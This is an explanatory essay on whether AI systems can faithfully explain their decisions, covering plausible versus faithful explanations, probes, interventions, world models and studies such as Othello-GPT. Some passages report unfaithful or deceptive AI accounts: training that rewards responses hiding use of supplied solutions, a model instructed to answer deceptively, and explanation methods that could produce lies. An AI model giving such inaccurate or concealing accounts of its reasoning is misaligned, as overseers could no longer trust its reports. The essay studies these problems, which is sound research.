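# Can AI Systems Explain Their Decisions? World Models, Internal Representations and Reported Reasons

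## What counts as an explanation of an AI system's decision?

An explanation of an AI system's decision is an account of what led the system to produce one output and not another. A doctor may need one to decide whether to follow a suggested diagnosis, a rejected applicant to contest the rejection, and an engineer to find a fault. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have changed the problem because they will write out reasons for almost any answer on request. These reasons usually read well, but that doesn't show that they are the real ones. Judging whether they are requires some idea of how the model produced the answer.

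### From text to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. It takes the text so far, gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one and appends it. It produces essays, diagnoses and refusals alike by repeating these steps on the lengthening text. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the model's only action is choosing the next token.

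Between the text and the probabilities lie the layers. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every layer reads these lists and adds something to them. The list at one layer and one position in the text is an activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which a layer has two parts: attention carries information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models, write the activation $h$ after layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling, as

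$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the activation once attention has made its contribution. An activation is therefore a running sum of everything the layers have added so far, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last one. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all of these numbers for any answer. The trouble is that they come without labels.

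Training sets the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what each layer adds. Pre-training adjusts the weights so that, across an enormous quantity of text, the model gives a high probability to the token that came next. That text is full of people explaining themselves, so the model learns what explanations sound like. Post-training then adjusts the model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

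Neither kind of reward compares an explanation with the activations behind the answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argued that such training favours explanations that convince people, possibly at the expense of true ones. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested a version of this concern by giving a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solution, and telling it not to use the solutions. Having the right solution in the prompt raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the book rose by only 1.6 points. They then sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one scored highest by a reward model, a network standing in for a human judge. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Some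 of the accuracy gain presumably came from better algebra. But the reward model receives only the text, and it scored correct responses lower when they acknowledged using the book than when they didn't.

### What a world model is

Many explanations refer to the decision-maker's expectations about what would happen and what would have happened otherwise. Having expectations requires a world model, which is an internal representation of the state of some part of the world and how it changes, including in response to actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives the example of someone looking at a photograph of a diver in mid-air. The viewer will assume there is a pool below the frame, expect a splash in a second or two, and know at once how the dive would end if the pool were empty, although the photograph shows none of this.

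The idea of a world model goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry internal models of the world and try out actions on them before acting. Engineers have since used the term for robot planners, video generators and much else, and the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) notes in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that the field has no agreed definition. Some researchers use the term for a representation of the current situation, while others use it for a system that predicts future ones. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adopts a modest core definition in which a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

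Oh also separates explicit world models, which a planner can run forward step by step, from implicit ones, where the predictive knowledge is in a network's representations and no separate part does the simulating. If a language model has a world model, it is most likely implicit. *From Tokens to States* treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the next state is the text with that token appended. Every language model trivially has a world model in this sense. The formalism is valid, but a model could satisfy it without representing anything about divers or pools.

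### Three places to look for an explanation

Someone who wants to know why a language model gave an answer can read the reasoning it wrote before the answer, ask it to explain the answer afterwards, or have someone else examine its internals. Reasoning text before the final answer is called chain of thought, and many current models produce it at length. A self-explanation is any account a model writes of its own decision.

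Whether a model writes its reasons before or after its answer affects what those reasons can explain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes two responses, adapted from real ones, to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. One system immediately answers "sugar cube", then defends this line by line, saying that the cube looks dark once it is in the coffee and that people keep sugar in high cupboards. A reasoning system first considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares how well they fit, and correctly answers "coffee bean". The first system wrote its defence after its answer, so the defence can at best describe what produced the answer. The reasoning system's chain of thought could have shaped its answer, because the model computes each later token from the text before it, but a model may also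 write out steps towards an answer it would have given anyway. Asking for reasons can also change the behaviour being studied. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking models for an explanation changes how accurately they answer.

An explanation read from a model's internals doesn't depend on what the model writes. Its most obvious drawback is that few people can understand it. A language model can restate the technical findings in plain words, but Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the result may omit causes, overinterpret the data or include invented causal claims.

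### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a human, and faithful if it correctly states what produced the decision. The terms are older, but the usual source for the distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application because the applicant's postcode ends in a 7. Saying that the income is too low for a loan of this size would be plausible but unfaithful. Citing the postcode would be faithful, but nobody would accept it as a reason. An explanation can also be faithful when the model's answer is wrong, as long as it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a prediction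 that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

People's ratings of explanations do not show whether the explanations are faithful, because anyone who could judge that by reading them would already understand the model and not need them. Measuring whether explanations improve people's work does not help much either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights would not show how the model decided.

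*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a plausible explanation that misled. In a dilemma where doing nothing kills four men and acting kills four women, GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing. It explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When other models used this explanation to predict GPT-5.2's behaviour, they all got it wrong. Cases this misleading made up about 7% for the most capable models and about 15% for two very small ones.

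Few explanations are entirely faithful or entirely unfaithful. An explanation can omit a cause, misstate one or invent one. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formally defines two of these errors for a single factor in the input. Let $I = 1$ if changing that factor changes the decision, and $I = 0$ otherwise; let $M = 1$ if the explanation mentions the factor, and $M = 0$ otherwise. The explanation is faithful about that factor if and only if $M = I$. It omits a cause when $I = 1$ and $M = 0$, and invents one when $I = 0$ and $M = 1$. The correlation between $I$ and $M$ over many cases gives a score, which a model cannot raise by mentioning every factor. The definition does not detect misstated causes. If an applicant was rejected because of their postcode, a letter saying the postcode counted in their favour would still be classed as faithful about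 that factor.

An explanation has to leave something out, because a few sentences can only approximate a computation over billions of numbers. Every method of explanation will therefore be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" for this reason, and proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. That seems right, and the question then becomes whether the omitted part would have mattered to the person asking.

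The distinction also applies to a model's reports on its own condition, though it can be hard to tell which side such a report falls on. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models a data-entry task they could not complete and had them rate their own "aversiveness" from 1 to 7 at every step. One tool was described as resetting the model's processing to a neutral state, but it changed nothing about the task. After using it, the models rated their aversiveness 1.17 points lower on average. The description may have just made lower ratings natural to write, or it may have altered something inside the models that the ratings accurately tracked. Szeider's data fit both readings, and choosing between them would require looking at the models' activations.

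### Probes and interventions

The simplest tool for that is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first layer of a translation system registers if the input is English or French. Researchers run many sentences through the system, save the activations, label each one with the language of its sentence, and train the probe to predict the label. Often the probe is only a weighted sum, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $g$ turns the sum into a label. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activation carries the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists what researchers have recovered this way: the grammatical structure of sentences, facts about the world, whether a statement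 is true, and the correct answer when the model's output was false. A sensible precaution is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's score is little evidence of what the activation contains.

In an intervention, researchers deliberately change an activation $h$ and check whether the output changes as predicted. They may delete the part of the activation that a probe relies on, replace it with the matching part from a different input, or add a chosen direction $v$, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To build a direction for refusal, for instance, they average the activations on requests that the model refuses and subtract the average on requests that it accepts. Adding or removing this direction can strongly change how often the model refuses. This result is evidence of cause and effect, which a probe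 alone does not provide. However, Barez and colleagues caution that moving an activation along one direction may disturb several things at once and produce the effect through an unintended mechanism.

The difference between the two tools matters because models carry a lot of information that they do not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes could still identify tense from the models' representations with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of this information seems to have come from the word embeddings, the ready-made lists of numbers that represented each word at the start of training. When the researchers started with random embeddings instead, the probes' accuracy fell to between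 60% and 63%.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, and measured how well it could still predict words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the method's logic into four checks: the information is there, removing it hurts performance, removing an equal amount of random information hurts less, and putting it back restores performance. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet deleting this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at about 94%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) reduced accuracy from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions from the activations reduced it to 56%, so much of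 the drop, but by no means all of it, came from removing that many directions, regardless of what they encoded.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in a newer model, Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The study trained a probe for truthfulness and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many rarely active components. Only about 12% of the components that the probe weighted most heavily were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing 16 of these shared components flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The gap was narrower in repeat runs with resampled data, at 10.5% for shared components and 5.9% for those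 that mattered only to the probe, so the latter still had some effect on the answers.

Barez and colleagues point out that a model's answer can stay the same after researchers delete something the model was using, because the model may hold the same information in several places or reach the same answer by another path.

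## Why should a world model make explanation possible?

Probes and interventions can show that a system holds some piece of information and that its output depends on it. Explaining a decision also requires knowing what outcome the system predicted, what else it could have done, and why it chose one option over the others. Some systems choose by predicting the outcome of each option and comparing the values of those outcomes. Such a system works out much of this information before it acts, so the material for an explanation should already be there when someone asks for one.

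Langley, Meadows and colleagues call the ability to give such answers "explainable agency" in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. Miller (2017) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and found that people explain deliberate actions mainly by what the person acting believed and wanted, which fits the argument well. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of the argument in *Active Inference*, where they write that a world model "guarantees explainability". They mean an agent that keeps explicit probabilities for the states the world might be in (its beliefs) and for the observations it favours (its preferences), and computes its actions from the two, so an observer can inspect every step. "Guarantees" is about right for such an agent because its designers gave each variable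 a meaning, but nobody assigned meanings to the activations of a language model.

### A courier with two routes

Consider an automated courier that has to cross a river. The tunnel always takes 30 minutes. The bridge takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 60 when it is icy. If the probability of ice is $p$, the bridge takes on average

$$T_{\text{bridge}} = 20(1-p) + 60p = 20 + 40p$$

minutes. This morning $p = 0.4$, which makes 36 minutes, so the courier takes the tunnel. The two routes are equally fast when $20 + 40p = 30$, that is, when $p = 0.25$. Below that, the courier would take the bridge.

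We can use these few numbers to answer many questions about the courier's choice. It chose the tunnel because it expected the trip to take 30 minutes, compared with an average of 36 by bridge, and it wanted the lower average. It would have chosen the bridge if the chance of ice had been below 25% or the tunnel delay had been more than six minutes. A different aim could also have changed its choice. If the parcel had to arrive within 25 minutes, the tunnel would always be too slow and the bridge would be fast enough 60% of the time, so the courier should take the bridge even with the same beliefs about ice.

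A lookup table could replace the calculation, listing a route for every forecast, with "tunnel" wherever the chance of ice is above 25%. It would produce the same choice this morning, and someone could partly explain that choice by reading the 25% threshold off the table. But the table contains no travel times and no preference for speed, so nothing in it explains why the threshold is 25% rather than 50%, though the person who filled it in may know. The two methods can also produce different choices. If roadworks lengthen the tunnel trip to 40 minutes and someone enters the new figure, the calculating courier switches to the bridge. The table has no column for roadworks, so it still gives "tunnel".

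### Three levels of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | Written as | A question about the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid x)$ | How long do bridge crossings usually take? |
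| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | How long will the trip take if the courier uses the bridge now? |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | The courier took the tunnel and needed 30 minutes. How long would the bridge have taken? |

Information from one level can answer questions at that level and below, but not above. Suppose bridge crossings average 24 minutes in the delivery records because couriers only used the bridge when the chance of ice was about 10%. That average is correct as an association, but it would be a misleading guide to this morning. The courier's figure of 36 minutes answers a second-level question. A third-level question is about what would have happened on one particular morning. If the bridge turns out to have been clear, the courier would have arrived in 20 minutes by crossing it, so its choice made the trip ten minutes longer through bad luck rather than a bad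 decision.

Pearl puts "Why?" at the third level, and so does Miller's survey. This could be a problem, because most world models answer second-level questions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot answer third-level questions by itself, no matter how much data it has. Its simplest example uses a hidden number $U$, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One action always has the outcome $U$. The other has the outcome $U$ in one possible world and $1-U$ in another. The records from these two worlds look identical, because each action produces the same spread of outcomes in both, and nobody can try both actions under the same $U$. But if one action gave 0.9, the other would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. The courier could face the same ambiguity, since a slow tunnel might mean that the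 whole city was slow or that traffic had moved from the bridge to the tunnel.

An extra assumption can close the gap. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* stresses that a real counterfactual keeps the hidden background circumstances fixed and changes only the action. When the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, like a boat's engine and a current, *Counterfactual World Models* does this by starting from the observed outcome $z$ and adding the difference that the world model $\mu$ predicts between the alternative action $a'$ and the actual one $a$:

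$$\hat{z}(a') = z + \mu(a') - \mu(a).$$

With the same world models, this raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96% on four simulated systems. It can fail when the disturbance scales the action, as when a worn motor delivers only part of any command.

The proof limits what a system can know about how its other options would have turned out much more than what it can know about why it chose as it did. What would have happened on the bridge depends on facts about the world that the courier never saw. But we can find out what would have made the courier take the bridge by running the courier's decision rule again on different inputs. If the rule involves chance, as when a language model samples its next token, a single rerun isn't enough, because the output may change for reasons unrelated to the input.

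### Why this rather than that?

Miller's survey found that people typically ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the second part unsaid. An explanation of a courier's trip therefore doesn't usually need the full causal history. Researchers call what happened the "fact" and what the questioner expected the "foil". *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. An explanation of that label could cite the beak, feathers, wings and feet. An explanation of why the label was crow rather than magpie should leave these out, because magpies have them too, and cite the missing white plumage.

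The right answer depends on the foil. The courier took the tunnel rather than the bridge because of the ice, but it took the tunnel rather than staying at the depot because it had a parcel to deliver. If it took the bridge yesterday, it may have chosen differently today because yesterday's forecast gave only a 10% chance of ice. A system that compares options has an advantage in answering such questions because the foil is often an option it has already evaluated. If someone asks about a ferry that was never among the options, the true answer is that the courier didn't consider it.

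Philosophers disagree about whether all causal explanations are contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts that they are and thinks older theories can handle the ones that are. The practical advantage of a shorter answer doesn't depend on who is right. A bigger practical problem is that someone has to guess the unstated foil. Miller's survey gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened the door because she was hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning.

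### Agents that show what they expected

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a group of methods that explain why an agent chose one action over another by comparing the outcomes it can expect from each. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent's world model could help ordinary people understand its failures.

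Their agent had an ordinary forward world model, $\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s$ is a state and $a$ an action. This model can predict what would have followed the action the user wanted, but the user probably knows that already. So the researchers also trained a reverse world model, $\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$, on the same experience played backwards. It takes the action the user wanted and its result, and generates a picture of the state that should have come before. The user can then compare this picture with the actual scene to see what was out of place.

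The researchers recruited 70 people online and showed them agents failing to make coffee in a simple game world, using made-up recipes with ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, they had either removed a non-essential object or moved, blocked or removed an essential one. They had trained the agents on one fixed layout so that these changes would make them fail. The 33 people in the control group saw a video and four snapshots. The other 37 also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent expected. Participants then chose the affected object from one list and what had happened to it from another, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly.

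People who saw the pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the control group. For the moved object, the figures were 86% and 33%. Both groups did poorly on the missing non-essential object, at 27% and 3%. The group with pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the control group.

The effect is large, but the setting suited the method. Every failure came from a mismatch between the usual layout and the current one, so a picture of the usual layout was close to an ideal hint. Singh and colleagues also did not test whether rearranging the world to match the picture would make the agent do what the user wanted. It might not, because the reverse model's formula doesn't contain the policy, the network that picks the actions. The picture shows a state from which the action would have led to the desired result, but the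 agent might not have chosen that action there. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Explanation as model reconciliation

What the pictures did was correct the viewers' idea of what the agent expected. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has built a general theory of explanation on this kind of correction, called model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start with two models of the same task. $M^R$ is the robot's own model, which lists the current situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. $M^H$ is the human's version of it. The robot has a plan $\pi^*$ that is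 the cheapest possible in $M^R$. Writing $C(\pi, M)$ for the cost of a plan in a model and $C^*_M$ for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model, the robot's plan needs explaining when

$$C(\pi^*, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}.$$

An explanation is a set of corrections to the human's model, $M^H$, all of them true in the robot's model, $M^R$. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. The ideal explanation is the complete one with the fewest corrections.

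In their example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees a pointless extra step. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it. The explanation can leave out the torso, because the tucking action lowers it anyway and the plan makes sense without that detail.

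The right explanation therefore depends on what the listener already believes. A customer who thinks the chance of ice is 5% expects the bridge to take 22 minutes on average, and needs to hear that the chance is 40%. Another customer knows the chance is 40% but thinks an icy crossing takes 40 minutes, which gives an average of 28, and needs to hear that the crossing takes 60. Both explanations are true and concern the same decision, but each would help only one of the customers.

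Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the theory on people in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first part, 22 participants played a search-and-rescue robot and explained its routes to a teammate with an outdated map. When participants were told only to show that the route was valid and the best available, most explanations listed every difference between the maps. When participants were also told to give as little information as possible, most gave the smallest complete explanation. In the second part, 27 people judged a robot's routes on 12 maps, and those who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly. However, several explanations can tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

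The theory assumes that the robot knows what the human believes, which is rarely realistic. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A language model compares the user's question with the robot's lists of known objects, visible objects and possible actions, and reports the mismatch. The robot may explain, for example, that it can't open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open. Because this explanation accurately reports the robot's mistaken belief, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system corrects its record.

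### Where the argument can fail

Fetch and the wheelchair robot have models made of statements that already mean something in English, and their programs use those statements to choose actions. The argument is much weaker without these two features.

A model of the world also differs from a model of oneself. The courier's equation describes bridges and ice, but not the courier's rule of picking the route with the lowest average time. No one can answer "what would have changed your choice?" without knowing that rule. Miller's survey concludes that an agent needs a separate model of its own decision-making to explain its decisions, but that this model may only approximate the real process. I think that is a sensible engineering proposal, but it brings back the problem of faithfulness, since the approximation can be wrong about the decision being explained.

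A learned policy may also bypass the world model. Singh and colleagues' agent trained its policy on the world model's predictions, but when it acts, the policy maps the current state directly to an action. The courier could work this way too, using a network trained on thousands of simulated mornings to map the forecast directly to a route. The equation might still be in memory, and a program could use it to report "36 minutes against 30". Those numbers would be correct and would show that the choice was good. Miller calls this a justification, as opposed to an explanation of how the decision came about. If the network mistakenly picks the tunnel at a 20% chance of ice, when the bridge averages 28 minutes, the equation can't be used to explain the choice.

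Conversely, a system can have knowledge of its world without a separate world model. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent trained only to collect reward in Crafter, the game that Singh and colleagues adapted. Part of the agent is a value function, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers changed one thing at a time in a scene and recorded the estimate. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and in 96% of the scenes tested the estimate was highest when both were present. So the network had learned the rule, not just that diamonds are good. But the agent couldn't state the rule, and the researchers found it because they already knew it and tested for it. The value function is used to train the policy, so finding the rule there doesn't prove that the policy uses it.

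### Five conditions

A system with a world model can explain its decisions, then, if five conditions hold.

1. The system must have the relevant knowledge and use it in the decision. This guards against explanations that describe reasoning which never took place. The lookup table fails because it has no expectations, and the trained network fails because it doesn't consult the ones in memory.

2. The process that writes the report must have access to that knowledge. Otherwise the result may be confabulation, a confident false statement made without any intent to deceive. If the courier's text generator receives only the route and the weather, it will probably write "because of the ice", as a person would. This morning that happens to be correct. On a day when the courier avoids the bridge because of an accident, it may write the same thing.

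3. The knowledge must be expressible in terms that the listener understands. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point out that many modern systems develop internal representations with no direct translation into human vocabulary. The danger is an accurate report that nobody can use, or a readable one that has lost the actual cause in translation.

4. The system must have reason to report truthfully. This guards against deception, and against a trained habit of giving whatever account people like best. Model reconciliation only allows corrections that are true in the robot's model. Without that rule, the shortest way to make the tunnel look sensible might be to tell the customer that the bridge is closed, and Sreedharan and colleagues describe how the same methods can produce lies. Training can also work against truthful reports without anyone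 intending it, as with the reward model that gave correct algebra answers lower scores when they acknowledged using the book. Researchers who try to elicit latent knowledge, meaning information that a model represents or uses but does not state when asked, are working on this condition.

5. Someone must be able to check the report. An explanation can be true without this, but nobody would have good grounds for relying on it, and failures of the other four conditions could go unnoticed. Checking is possible because explanations have consequences. If the courier's account is true, it will take the bridge when the chance of ice falls to 20%, and also when the tunnel trip lengthens to 40 minutes. The lookup table passes the first test and fails the second. Naderi and colleagues had a similar opportunity when their agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. They suspected that it did so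 because little reward remained late in the game and losing health cost points, while death by lava cost nothing. When they added a penalty for dying, the behaviour stopped. A claim about how long the bridge would have taken this morning is harder to test, unless somebody else happened to drive across it.

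## Do language models have world models that could support explanations?

Somebody wrote the courier's world model, but pre-training only trains a language model to predict the next token, so any world model it has must have formed during that training. Whether one forms determines whether the system meets the first of the five conditions, that the relevant knowledge exists and the system uses it in the decision. Researchers have mostly studied this in small artificial worlds, because there they know the truth and can compare the model with it.

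### A board game learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares some distance away. The model, Othello-GPT, was not given the rules or shown the board. It was trained to predict the next square in 20 million games of random legal play, each written as a list of squares such as "F4".

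The trained network's top prediction on new games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorized games. When the researchers retrained it without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that only computed weighted sums got at least 20% of squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Similar probes got about 26% wrong on an untrained copy of the network, so training must have put the information in the activations, rather than the more flexible probes computing the board themselves.

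The weighted sums had failed because they were used to predict the colour of each disc. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a simple probe can read the board when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. This encoding is convenient for a model that predicts both players' moves. A question about the white discs therefore uses a category that the model does not use, although translating between the two is easy in this case.

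To find out whether Othello-GPT used the board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time inside it. They took an activation $h$, a probe $p$ and a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square, and adjusted the activation in small steps:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(h), B')}{\partial h}.$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They made this change at a middle layer and every layer after it, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on $B'$. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 with the intervention and 2.59 without it. The results on these impossible boards are stronger evidence, since nothing like them was in the training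 data.

Li and colleagues also used the method to explain individual moves. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much less probable the predicted move became. For the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones holding the discs that made the move legal, which is also how an Othello player would explain the move. For a second model, trained on about 112,000 championship games, many other squares mattered too, presumably because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

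Othello-GPT is still a limited example. The experiments found a representation of the current board, not of what would happen after each move, and its training did not teach it to prefer one legal move to another. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose neural network picks strong moves, comes closer to having a world model that could support explanations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network represents the best future moves and that in certain positions its choice depends heavily on those representations. In those positions, it could be literally true that the network chose a move because of the moves it expected to follow.

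### A street map with impossible streets

A program can score highly for legal moves without keeping any record of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

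Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained transformers on the shortest routes, on shortest routes computed with randomly altered street lengths, or on random walks through the city. The model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

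The researchers then tested whether the models had a consistent map. They took two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a consistent map should accept the same ones. They also took pairs of different situations, found continuations that were legal in only one of the two, and measured how many of these the model judged correctly. Finally, they added detours by randomly replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones.

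| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing only 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes. The researchers also drew the map implied by the routes of the model trained on random walks. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional mistakes in following a correct map would not explain the impossible streets.

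The table also shows a limit of probes. A probe could read the current intersection from the shortest-route model 91% of the time, so the information was there. But in nine out of ten pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination, the model accepted different continuations depending on the route already taken. If this model could talk, and explained a turn by naming its current intersection and its destination, the explanation would sound complete but leave out a cause.

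Variety in the training data seems to help. The random-walk model handled detours far better than the others, and when Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two Othello models, the one trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly. They also tested language models of the time on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this figure is weak evidence about current models, but the result still shows that a system can solve a task without having a consistent model of it.

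### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing about gravity. Newton's laws explained the orbits and also answered questions that Kepler's laws could not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer could go from predicting orbits to learning the laws that explain them. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of planet positions, and its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999.

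They then gave the model a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics this should have been easy, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The model predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and ran it on the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different law for each sample. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When they ran the same procedure on a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

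The same study includes a similar test on Othello. A model trained further to output the whole board often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was recovering "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. This doesn't contradict the earlier interventions, which tested whether a model uses its board representation for its original task. The newer test examines what a model relies on when it learns another task. A model that recovers only enough of the board to predict legal moves could still explain why a move is legal, but it might be wrong about who is ahead.

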